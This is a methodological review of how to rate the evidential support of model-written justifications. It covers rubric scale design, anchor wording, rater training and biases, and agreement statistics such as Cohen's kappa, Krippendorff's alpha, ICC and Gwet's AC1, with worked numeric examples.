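| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxic language (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

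The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six datasets, but the task and the choice of judge mattered far more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o alone reached 0.816 and the much smaller Mistral-7B reached 0.596. With only 25 items per dataset, some of the gaps between scales could be due to chance.

The experiment has limited bearing on support scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues let raters use fractions on every scale, so someone using 0–5 could give 3.5 or 3.7. This isolated the effect of the numeric range, but it meant they did not test the number of levels. None of the datasets contained justifications with cited evidence. The news summaries came closest, because raters compared each summary with its article, but they also had to consider relevance, coherence and fluency. The instructions for summaries described only the two ends of the scale. The results are a reason to prefer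 0–5 to 0–10 for general ratings without anchors, but they don't show whether three anchored levels work better than five.

Other experiments confirm that scores from different scales aren't interchangeable. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and found that changing only the scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories of a user, used 30 samples to compare rubrics with 5 to 10 points. Three LLM judges agreed most on the 5-point version, but no shorter scale was tested. To score whether a model had made good use of a memory, the researchers chose three levels (failure, partial success and success) because they could not reliably validate finer distinctions in a pilot.

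### Whether fewer levels raise agreement or hide disagreement

The best-known argument for two levels comes from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Experts and LLM judges decided whether long research reports satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy expert-written criteria. Their agreement, measured by macro F1, was 0.53–0.57 with three levels and 0.72–0.76 with two. Macro F1 averages how well the judge reproduces each of the experts' labels. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

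The two-level figures, however, come from relabelling every "partially satisfied" verdict as "not satisfied", which removes any disagreement between those two labels without resolving it. Guessing is also easier with fewer labels. If the labels were equally common, random guesses would score about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. If we rescale the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, the rise from 0.55 to 0.73 becomes a smaller one, from about a third to just under a half.

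*SimInter* shows the problem more clearly. When the researchers merged "supported" with "partially supported", and "unsupported" with "contradicted", the share of claims on which students A and B agreed jumped from 60.0% to 93.3%. Yet their kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.20. After the merger, A gave a positive label to 93.3% of claims and B to 98.1%. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on

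0.933 × 0.981 + 0.067 × 0.019 ≈ 0.917,

or 91.7% of claims. A and B improved on this by 1.7 points out of a possible 8.3, which gives a kappa of 0.20. Kappa also fell for B and C, from 0.43 to 0.11, and rose for A and C, from 0.19 to 0.37. Kappa can be too harsh when nearly all labels are the same, and a statistic designed for that situation, Gwet's AC1, came out at 0.89. The students did agree that most claims had at least some support. The merger simply removed the question on which they had disagreed.

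Yes-or-no questions can improve agreement among judges if the questions are more specific than the scale they replace. Lee and colleagues (2024) tested CheckEval, which breaks a general quality rating into a checklist of such questions, and average agreement among 12 LLM judges rose by 0.45. CheckEval changes the content of the questions as well as the number of levels, so the gain may come mostly from the content.

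Longer scales also have a weakness, because judges may use only part of them. In *Autorubric* (2026), an LLM judge chose the right level on 44.4% of ordinal ratings and came within one level on 87.3%, but it tended to avoid the middle levels. The researchers warn that these results don't show that two levels are the best default, because they did not test the same criteria on scales of different lengths.

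The safest way to rate support is to use three levels and merge them during analysis if necessary. The report can then give the results before and after merging, along with the share of ratings at each level.

### Wording the anchors

The anchors deserve more effort than the number of levels. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges needed both a reference answer and a description of each score to match human ratings well. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to each criterion improved judges' agreement with experts by about 1 to 4 percentage points. But when an LLM expanded and rephrased the criteria, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points.

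LLM editing had a milder effect in *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026). Han and Kim identified the parts of a rubric on which five LLM judges disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite only those parts. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance, but their agreement with human experts did not measurably change. Neither kind of agreement clearly improved on the other two datasets. The results probably differ partly because Han and Kim told the editor not to add new ideas, whereas the LLM in *ResearchRubrics* added its own qualifications and examples.

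More detail can also make judges stricter without making them more accurate. In a task where judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, while design choices rarely affected accuracy. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed instructions made scores more consistent across differently worded prompts but hardly improved the judge's ability to tell good items from bad. People therefore need to write the anchors and check any revision against expert grades as well as agreement among judges.

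### A rubric for the trial example

Using this rubric, the rater checks one claim at a time against all the passages cited for it, chooses one level of support, and then fills in the two yes-or-no fields.

| Grade or field | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | The passages state the whole claim in any wording, or it follows from them by a step the rater can write down | "Randomised 212 adults [P1]" |
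| Partial support | The passages back part of the claim, or a weaker version of it, but not all of it | "Randomised 212 older adults [P1]" |
| No support | The passages back no part of the claim, even if they are about the same subject | "No extension [P2]" |
| Contradiction | Yes, if any passage conflicts with any part of the claim; the rater copies the conflicting words | "No extension [P2]": yes |
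| Unsure | Yes, if the rater hesitated between levels; the rater writes down why | "About 129 adults entered the extension [P1, P2]": yes |

Borderline cases need rules that raters can look up:

- "Randomised 221 adults [P1]" gets partial support and a yes for contradiction. P1 confirms that the trial randomised adults but gives a different number.
- A claim that is more specific than its source gets partial support. *MedCite* (2025), which grades citations in medical answers, has a similar rule for a statement about one treatment when the source discusses only the class it belongs to. A claim that is less specific can still get full support: "more than 200 adults" follows from 212.
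- If one cited passage backs the claim and another conflicts with it, the rater grades support from the first and records a contradiction. A claim can therefore have full support and a contradiction at once.
- "Only" in "only 12 weeks" belongs with the claim that there was no extension, so that raters don't count the same error twice.
- If the model mentions the 12 weeks and leaves out the extension, the claim gets full support and the rater adds a note about the omission. The AIS instructions would fail a misleading omission, but here a lower grade would give "partial" a second meaning.
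- Doubt doesn't lower a grade. For the 129 adults, the rater gives full support and writes down the calculation and the assumption behind it.
- Style and the correctness of the decision don't affect the grade.

The trial justification gets full support for the headcount and the 12 weeks, and no support with a contradiction for the extension. If the project needs one grade for the whole text, it can give full support when every claim is fully supported, no support when no claim has any, and partial support otherwise. The overall grade should also note any contradiction, so this justification gets "partial support, with a contradiction". The grader still needs to do the separate check on the claims that the decision depends on.

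## Collecting ratings from people, and what goes wrong

Researchers often don't report how people applied a rubric. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers in which people judged long texts written by models. Only about half of them included the guidelines that raters followed. Without those details, readers can't tell how much a result depends on who did the rating and how the researchers combined the scores.

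### How much depends on the panel

Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, took 500 pairs of patient complaints and diagnoses from Russian medical records and had GPT-3.5 explain why each diagnosis fitted the complaints. Three doctors judged whether each diagnosis was a reasonable hypothesis and, if they accepted it, checked the explanation for errors. All three accepted the diagnosis in 388 cases. At least two doctors found errors in 20 of those explanations (5%), and at least one doctor found errors in 115 (30%).

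Ninety-five explanations drew an objection from only one of the three doctors. The doctors also differed in strictness, finding errors in 20%, 7% and 9% of the explanations. If each had picked explanations at random at those rates, about 14 would have had two or more objections, so the actual figure of 20 is not far above chance. On inspection, though, many of the lone objections raised valid concerns that the other two doctors had missed. The researchers put the true error rate between 5% and 30%. When missing an error could be dangerous, someone should review every objection instead of relying on a majority vote.

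A panel can also agree that everything is good without agreeing on how to rank it. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 practising managers rated an LLM's recommendations for ten business scenarios from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including how well the LLM justified them. The mean rank correlation across all 120 pairs of managers was .158, where 1 means that both managers put the items in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. But the average score on every quality was between 4.45 and 4.66, so most ratings must have been 4s and 5s, which left few differences to rank. The low correlation shows that one manager's ranking is a poor guide to another's, but not that the managers disagreed about whether the recommendations were good.

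Averaging over more raters makes the ratings more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate this effect, predicts that the average ratings from two separate panels of 16 such managers would correlate at about .75, compared with .48 for panels of five and .36 for panels of three. These estimates are rough because the formula treats raters as interchangeable.

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 health care studies in which people judged LLM answers. At least 47 used five raters or fewer, and 22 of those used only one or two. Most studies used 5-point scales or rubrics that the researchers had written themselves. Five studies didn't define the qualities they were rating. "Usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study.

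The limitation these studies reported most often was that their raters were subjective. Some said that raters interpreted the same criterion differently, struggled to tell neighbouring levels apart, or had too little training. Yang and colleagues recommend defining every level, giving examples, and holding practice rounds. The advice is sensible, but their review describes what researchers do and did not test whether these steps improve the ratings.

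### The procedure, in order

1. Choose raters who can understand the evidence and who suit the question. Yang and colleagues found studies in which clinicians judged how easily patients would understand an answer, which patients could have judged better. A rater of the trial justification needs to know what an extension is. Three raters per item are enough to reveal a lone objection, but ranking similar models takes more.

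2. Train the raters on examples that already have agreed scores, including borderline cases. Mei and colleagues spent three weeks training three people to record what papers reported. The trainees discussed the instructions, worked through ten papers alone, went over their answers with a lead researcher, and then did five more papers. The team also clarified ambiguous definitions along the way. On the last five papers, the trainees matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Agreement was therefore only moderate even after careful training on fairly factual questions. A lead researcher later checked 105 of the papers that others had done.

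3. Hide which model wrote the justification and whether its decision was right. Raters will usually see the decision itself, because the justification mentions it. In the trial example, they would know that the model excluded the study but not that the reviewers included it. They should not see other raters' scores or a machine's grade either. Judging which claims the decision depends on should come after the support scores, because the decision rule could reveal the right answer.

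4. Require a quotation from the evidence for every score. For "no support" there may be nothing to quote, so the rater notes where they looked.

5. Give each rater the items in a different random order, with the models mixed together. Claims that share a source can stay together to save time. When Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, had people check long summaries clause by clause, the first five clauses of a summary took a median of 116 seconds each, against 41 seconds for all clauses, because raters were still getting to know the source.

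6. Repeat some items, perhaps one in ten, after a week or more. Raters should not know about this in advance. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, asked workers to redo their ratings only once the week was over.

7. Let raters discuss disagreements only after they have all scored independently, and keep the original scores. Otherwise the most confident rater can sway the others, and the agreement figures will be too high. If the discussion exposes an unclear anchor, reword it and rescore every item it affects, including those on which raters agreed.

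The set should also include control items, whose correct scores the organisers already know. Several of the faults below are hard to detect without them.

### Style, persuasion and known outcomes

Raters can mistake confident wording for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers prompted models to answer more or less assertively, then had crowdworkers and experts check the answers for errors. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. The experts' judgements matter because the prompts changed the content of the answers as well as the tone. For example, asking for less assertive answers raised the rate of refusal errors from 3.5% to 24%.

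Length may have a similar effect, since a longer justification can look more thorough, but the evidence for this is weaker. The same researchers also varied the complexity of the answers, which made no significant difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported. A warning sign of either problem is that scores rise with length or polish among justifications whose claims are equally well supported. Grading claims one at a time in plain wording removes most of the temptation to reward length or polish. To test for these effects, organisers can include terse and polished versions of the same justification. Both must make identical claims, because adding a word like "probably" changes what the evidence has to support.

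A justification is also an argument, so it can change a rater's mind without adding any evidence. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against both the right and the wrong answer to each of 100 commonsense questions. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for a bedroom because it is private, and against it because many people share theirs. Participants gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

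| Answer rated | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, social situations | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Wrong, social situations | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Right, general knowledge | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Wrong, general knowledge | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

People rated right answers lower when given arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt something obvious when someone argues for it. However, the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so it is safer to compare the ratings given with arguments for and against, which differed by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

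These participants had no source to check, so the effect on ratings of support may be smaller. But reading a justification still biases raters' judgment of the decision. All three doctors in the clinical study accepted more diagnoses when they saw an explanation than when they didn't (one accepted 426 with explanations and 399 without). Researchers who need raters' opinions of the decision should collect them before showing the justification.

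Knowing whether the decision was right can also influence the score, an effect called outcome bias. A rater who knows that the reviewers included the trial may search for the model's mistake and find the extension in P2, while a rater who believes the exclusion was right may miss it. The clinical study can't show how large this effect is, because the doctors assessed an explanation only after accepting the diagnosis. For the same reason, its error rates of 5% and 30% don't cover explanations of diagnoses that the doctors rejected.

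Higher scores for right decisions may be a sign of outcome bias, but right decisions may also have better support. A small experiment can separate the two explanations by telling only half the raters the outcome and comparing the two groups' scores on the same items. The main remedy is to hide the outcome, but experts can often guess the right decision, so the form should include a question about whether they think they know it.

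### Memory and careless reading

Experts can recognise a claim as true and forget to check whether the passage supports it. The clinical study provides weak evidence of this. One of the researchers, who had medical expertise, re-examined 40 explanations that at least two doctors had flagged. The doctors' comments mentioned invented links between symptoms and conditions in 30 of them, and the researcher found such links in 23. But the doctors mentioned invented symptoms in only 12, and the researcher found them in 24. Spotting an invented link takes medical knowledge, whereas anyone can spot an invented symptom by rereading the patient's complaints. The doctors may have relied on their knowledge and skimmed the record, though they may also have stopped commenting after finding one error.

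Organisers can test whether raters rely on memory by including a claim that is true but missing from the evidence. For example, "Random assignment reduces selection bias [P1]" is true, but P1 only reports that the trial randomised 212 adults. A rater who marks the claim as fully supported is grading from memory. The quotation rule helps prevent this, because the rater will have nothing to quote. Experts can record what they know from elsewhere in a separate note.

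Raters without expertise tend to accept what they are shown. Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, had 354 untrained people check answers to questions against Wikipedia passages. Half of the 100 answers were wrong, and the researchers told participants that the system was wrong about half the time. Participants still marked about 71% of the answers as correct. Those who saw no explanation recognised 90% of the right answers but only about 45% of the wrong ones. Highlighting how the wording of the question matched the passage raised the share of wrong answers recognised to about 50%.

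Time pressure makes careless reading more likely. Tang and colleagues paid crowdworkers $5 to rate 20 summaries of five news articles, which usually took about 20 minutes. Articles in CNN/DailyMail, one of the two collections they used, average about 800 words. Reading five of them would take most of the 20 minutes, so many workers probably didn't read them in full. Krishna and colleagues paid freelancers for the time they actually took, and almost all of those surveyed said it was necessary to read the entire source.

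Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source doesn't replace reading it. In a test by Krishna and colleagues, raters' accuracy in judging clauses was 92% with highlights and 93% without. Raters found highlights least useful when a summary was wrong, since the source then has no supporting sentence to highlight.

Accuracy was much higher in that test than in the one by Lamm and colleagues, perhaps partly because Krishna and colleagues created their errors by changing names or adding negations, while Lamm and colleagues used real mistakes by a strong system. Control items should therefore contain real model errors, or raters will look more careful than they are. Missed control items, implausibly short times and quotations that don't match the score are all signs of carelessness. Organisers should decide before they start how many failures lead to retraining or to dropping a rater's scores.

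### Uneven use of the scale

Some raters avoid the ends of a scale, perhaps to save them for better or worse cases. Palta and colleagues suggest that seeing arguments may also have this effect, since an argument for an answer discourages low ratings and an argument against it discourages high ones. Their results fit this only partly. When participants saw both arguments, ratings of right answers fell by about 0.7 points, but ratings of wrong answers barely moved towards the middle in one set of questions and moved slightly away from it in the other.

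On a support scale, raters with this habit give "partial" to control items that clearly have full support or none. Practice with clear examples of both helps, as does the rubric's "unsure" field.

Raters may also use different parts of the scale. Tang and colleagues compared the ranges of scores that pairs of workers gave to the same summaries. The overlap averaged 67% of the pair's combined range for CNN/DailyMail and 88% for XSum, where the summaries varied more in quality. If a strict rater scores mostly one model's justifications, that model will look worse than it is. Having every rater score all the models avoids this.

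When most scores are near the top of the scale, it is hard to tell models apart. On CNN/DailyMail, the four summarisation systems averaged between 3.86 and 4.02 out of 5. The managers' ratings were also high, with a low correlation. The justifications may really be good, though. If raters catch the errors in the control items, the high scores are probably deserved, and telling the models apart will take harder cases or direct comparison. If raters miss the errors, they are being too lenient and need more training.

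Drift is a gradual change in how strict a rater is. People may become stricter as they learn which errors to look for, or more lenient as they tire. When 43 workers repeated their ratings for Tang and colleagues after a week, their scores on the 5-point scale changed by an average of 0.92 points. Two numbers picked at random from 1 to 5 differ by 1.6 on average, so the workers were clearly inconsistent. But the 0.92-point average doesn't show whether they became stricter or more lenient.

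The doctors in the clinical study reassessed 131 cases after more than a month and gave the same verdict on errors in 72%, 82% and 92% of them. Because GPT-3.5 had written new explanations for the second round, some of the changed verdicts may have been justified.

Drift shows up as a steady rise or fall in scores on control or repeated items. If raters score one model's justifications in the first week and another's in the third, drift will look like a difference in quality between the models. Scoring the justifications in random order prevents this, but it doesn't correct the scores. When control scores start to move, the raters need retraining and the affected batches need rescoring.

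### Alternatives to rating each item

If the aim is only to find out which model is better, raters can make paired comparisons, choosing the better of two justifications each time. This avoids differences in how people use a scale, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and 100 items make 4,950 pairs. Paired comparisons also don't show how well supported each justification is, because raters have to pick a winner even if neither has any support. And unless the instructions define "better" as better supported, raters may favor something else, such as the irrelevant citations people voted for in *Search Arena*.

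Best-worst scaling needs fewer judgements. Raters see several items, often four, and choose only the best and worst. With four items, those two choices settle five of the six pairwise orderings. Tang and colleagues compared this method with ratings of factual consistency, using 100 articles from each collection and summaries by four systems. They also tried a 10-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers scored the gap between best and worst from 1 to 3.

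The first figure in each cell below is Krippendorff's alpha for individual summaries. The second is split-half reliability, the correlation between the systems' scores from two separate groups of workers.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, 5 points | 0.04; 0.46 | 0.22; 0.93 |
| Rating, 10 points | 0.13; 0.51 | 0.30; 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16; 0.88 | 0.25; 0.90 |
| Best-worst scaling with size of gap | 0.29; 0.92 | 0.31; 0.93 |

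Best-worst scaling did much better than ratings on CNN/DailyMail, where the systems were close in quality, and about as well on XSum, where they differed more. The split-half figures are based on only four systems, so they could change considerably by chance. Even the highest alpha, 0.31, is low, so these methods may be good enough to rank systems but not to judge a single summary.

Forcing people to choose helps only if there is a real difference between the items. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that ranking was more reliable than rating for coherence but not for repetition. Most summaries had almost no repetition and got the top score of 7, so ranking them without allowing ties may have been arbitrary. Best-worst scaling also doesn't show the order of the two middle items. Like paired comparison, it doesn't show how good the items are in absolute terms, so if four models all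 wrote that the trial had no extension, one of them would still be ranked best.

Checking a summary claim by claim still gives an absolute score, and it shows where the errors are. Krishna and colleagues tested this on 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles. Three raters either scored each summary as a whole or marked, yes or no, whether the source supported each clause. Rating by clause reduced the standard deviation between raters, on a 100-point scale, from 18.5 to 6.8 for stories. For biomedical articles, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3 in one set and from 11.7 to 9.3 in another. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

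The checklist may not explain the whole drop for stories, because the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study with its own raters. Averaging many yes-or-no answers also cancels out some individual mistakes, which makes the total score more reliable but doesn't mean that raters agreed more about any particular clause.

Checklists take longer, so Krishna and colleagues also tried checking a random half of the clauses. The ranking of the summaries stayed close to the one from checking every clause (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30–40%. This shortcut is riskier for short justifications. A rater who checked two randomly chosen claims of the three in the trial justification would miss "no extension" a third of the time.

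Like any claim score, a checklist doesn't capture how claims connect, and by default it weights them all equally. It is still the best starting point for scoring support, provided raters check decisive claims and overall conclusions separately. Comparisons are worth adding when several models have justified decisions about the same cases and their checklist scores are too close to tell the models apart.

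## Measuring agreement and repeatability

A table of counts can show how two raters scored the same justifications. In this invented example, raters A and B each graded the same 100 justifications as 0 (no support), 1 (partial support) or 2 (full support).

| | B: 0 | B: 1 | B: 2 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 0** | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| **A: 1** | 3 | 12 | 8 | 23 |
| **A: 2** | 1 | 9 | 54 | 64 |
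| **Total for B** | 12 | 25 | 63 | 100 |

If the rows held one rater's first scores and the columns held the same rater's scores a month later, the table would show repeatability instead of agreement. The statistics are the same for both.

### Percent agreement and kappa

*Percent agreement* is the share of items that both raters score the same. Here it is (8 + 12 + 54) / 100, or 74%.

Some of that agreement would occur even if the raters never looked at the evidence. A gives full support to 64% of the justifications and B to 63%. If they handed out grades at random in those proportions, they would both choose full support 0.64 × 0.63 = 40% of the time. Adding the other two levels gives the expected agreement:

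Pe = 0.13 × 0.12 + 0.23 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.63 = 0.476

*Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the raters covered. With Po for the observed agreement,

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.74 − 0.476) / (1 − 0.476) = 0.50

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected from unrelated scores, and negative for anything less.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that Pe, the baseline people call "chance agreement", follows from a model of how raters would hand out scores. It doesn't measure how often they actually guessed. The statistician Kilem Gwet objects to Cohen's model in a handbook chapter, *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*. Multiplying the two raters' proportions gives a probability of agreement only if their ratings are independent, and the ratings of two people who read the same evidence usually aren't. The objection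 is fair if someone reads Pe as the share of scores that were lucky guesses. It matters less if they only compare the observed agreement with how often two unrelated sets of scores with these totals would match.

### Weighted kappa

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between no support and full support the same as one between partial and full. *Weighted kappa* gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with distance:

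weighted κ = 1 − (observed penalty) / (expected penalty)

Linear weights count a one-level disagreement as 1 point and a two-level disagreement as 2. Quadratic weights square the distance, so they count these as 1 and 4. In the table, 24 justifications have scores one level apart and 2 have scores two levels apart. Random scoring with the same totals would produce 36.5 and 15.9 on average.

| Weights | Observed penalty | Expected penalty | Kappa |
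|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 + 2 = 26 | 36.5 + 15.9 = 52.4 | 0.50 |
| Linear | 24 + 2 × 2 = 28 | 36.5 + 2 × 15.9 = 68.2 | 0.59 |
| Quadratic | 24 + 4 × 2 = 32 | 36.5 + 4 × 15.9 = 100.0 | 0.68 |

A and B rarely disagree by two levels, so their weighted kappa rises as the penalty for such disagreements increases. If a project requires a weighted kappa of at least 0.61, the same scores fail with linear weights and pass with quadratic ones.

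Neither set of weights is inherently correct. Both assume equal steps between the levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. Quadratic weights also treat a two-level disagreement as four times as serious as a one-level disagreement. They usually give the highest figure on real data, so researchers who choose weights after seeing the scores may pick them for that reason. Researchers should choose the weights beforehand and name them in the report.

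If every justification below full support goes to a human reviewer, raters need to agree only on which ones to send. Merging levels 0 and 1 in the table gives 81% agreement on that decision and a kappa of 0.59. With two levels, there is no need to choose weights for kappa.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both score everything. Larger projects often share out the work, so that each justification gets scores from three of a dozen people. *Krippendorff's alpha* allows any number of raters and tolerates missing scores:

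α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if all the scores were pooled and paired at random. An item with only one score drops out because there is nothing to compare it with. Fleiss' kappa also handles several raters, but it requires every item to have the same number of ratings (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*).

Calculating alpha also requires a definition of the distance between scores. For A and B, alpha is 0.51 if all disagreements count equally and 0.68 if they count by squared distance. The ordinal version, which treats two levels as further apart when more scores lie between them, gives 0.65. Readers of a report that mentions only "alpha" can't tell which definition was used.

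The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) treats the scores as numbers. It estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. James lists six versions. For single scores, the choice is often between two:

- ICC(2,1) treats the raters as a sample from a larger pool. If one rater is always stricter than another, that counts as error.
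- ICC(3,1) treats these raters as the only ones of interest and measures consistency. A constant difference in strictness doesn't count against them.

Suppose rater A gives half the justifications a 0 and half a 1, while rater B scores each one a level higher. They never agree, but their ordinary correlation and ICC(3,1) are both 1 because B's scores always differ from A's by the same amount. ICC(2,1) is about 0.33. ICC(2,1) is normally the better choice for support scores, because "full" should mean the same thing whoever awards it.

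In the original table, A and B have the same average score, 1.51, so the two versions are practically equal, at 0.68. Quadratic kappa, which is closely related to the ICC, has the same value. The ICC therefore also assumes equal steps.

### When almost every score is the same

Suppose the model improves and the two raters score another 100 justifications:

| | B: 0 | B: 1 | B: 2 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
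| **A: 0** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **A: 1** | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **A: 2** | 0 | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| **Total for B** | 1 | 6 | 93 | 100 |

Agreement has risen to 90%, but kappa has fallen from 0.50 to 0.24. Both raters now give full support 93% of the time, so random scoring would already produce agreement of

Pe = 0.01² + 0.06² + 0.93² = 0.869

That leaves 13.1 percentage points of possible agreement above chance, and the raters achieved 3.1 of them. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the *kappa paradox*.

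*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but a different baseline. If πk is the average share of scores that the raters give to level k, and K is the number of levels,

Pe = [π1(1 − π1) + … + πK(1 − πK)] / (K − 1)

For the second table, this gives (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 2 = 0.066, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.066) / (1 − 0.066) = 0.89. Gwet assumes that raters guess only on some items, and treats evenly spread scores as a sign of guessing. His baseline therefore drops when most scores fall on one level, while Cohen's rises. When scores are evenly spread, the two coefficients differ little. In a two-category example in Gwet's chapter, with 75% agreement and fairly balanced categories, kappa is 0.51 and AC1 is 0.50.

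Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 in all cases. They had three people classify 57 randomised trials. For 84% of the trials, all three agreed on whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, and the paper considers the AC1 figure the plausible one.

The counts from Zec and colleagues suggest that their three raters agreed very well that most trials randomised individuals but could hardly identify the exceptions. One rater found no community trials. The other two found four and six, and the agreement figures imply that they had only one trial in common. AC1 was 0.78 for another question, the type of trial design, even though Zec and colleagues say that their raters lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs.

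Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, give the extreme case of two raters who each pass 90% of items and fail 10%, but never fail the same one. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest figure possible with those totals. Kappa is −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76. AC1 can also be high when the raters' scores are unrelated. If A and B had scored the second set of justifications at random in their usual proportions, AC1 would have been 0.86, barely below the 0.89 they achieved.

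The low kappa is therefore informative. A and B each graded seven justifications below full support, but only two justifications were on both lists. That small overlap is a concern for anyone using these raters to find badly supported justifications, despite the 90% agreement.

But kappa also depends on how common each level is, so a low value does not prove that the raters are poor. Suppose two raters each choose correctly between two levels 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 75% of items. Their kappa will be 0.49 if the levels are equally common, but 0.26 if 90% of the items belong at one level. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) reports a similar reply to Gwet from the statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who say it is hard for any measure to reach high reliability when the items are very alike.

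Kappa is also unstable in this situation. In the second table, quadratic kappa is 0.47. If both raters had given a 2 to the one justification they both graded 0, agreement would still be 90%, but quadratic kappa would be 0.11. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several forms of kappa. But the paper also cites Vach and Gerke's point that switching to AC1 changes what is being estimated, so AC1 is not a replacement for kappa.

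This problem occurs in real evaluations of model output. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators graded a system that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments. They gave the form of the summaries the same grade 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. These exact figures would result if, for example, one annotator marked down one of 14 summaries and the other marked down two different ones. On a measure with well-spread values, the same annotators reached a weighted kappa of 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights.

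For skewed scores, a report should start with the table of counts, because readers can calculate any coefficient from it. Next to percent agreement and kappa, it should give the agreement for each level separately:

agreement on a level = 2 × (items both raters put there) / (A's total + B's total for that level)

| Level | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 64% | 100% (one justification) |
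| Partial support | 50% | 17% |
| Full support | 85% | 95% |

These figures show that the raters in the second set agree on what has full support but almost never on what has partial support. AC1 can be reported alongside them if it is named, but it shouldn't replace kappa just because kappa was low.

Planning for skew when choosing the sample is better still. If a pilot suggests that 93% of justifications will get full support, the reliability study can include more of those likely to get less, perhaps by picking ones that an earlier grader marked down. The resulting kappa is more informative about difficult cases, but it describes the enriched sample, so readers need to know how that sample was chosen and how scores are normally distributed.

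### How many raters and how many justifications

The earlier estimates for panels of managers came from the *Spearman–Brown formula*. If the reliability of one rater's scores is r, the reliability of the average of k raters' scores is

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.33, three raters give a reliability of 0.99 / 1.66 = 0.60, and five give 1.65 / 2.32 = 0.71. Reaching 0.80 takes about 8 raters, and 0.90 takes about 18. Rewriting the anchors and retraining the raters is probably cheaper at that point, since raising r from 0.33 to 0.50 would let three raters reach 0.75.

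The formula also assumes that raters make independent errors. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of one rater's haste or bad day, but not of a mistake they all make.

A report also has to give the reliability of the scores that people will use. James separates the ICC for one rater, such as ICC(2,1), from the ICC for an average, such as ICC(2,k). ICC(2,k) is the right figure if five people score every justification and their scores are averaged. If they score only a pilot sample together and then divide up the rest, with one person per justification, the final scores have only the reliability of a single rater. It would then be wrong to report the five-rater figure of 0.71 when the single-rater figure is 0.33.

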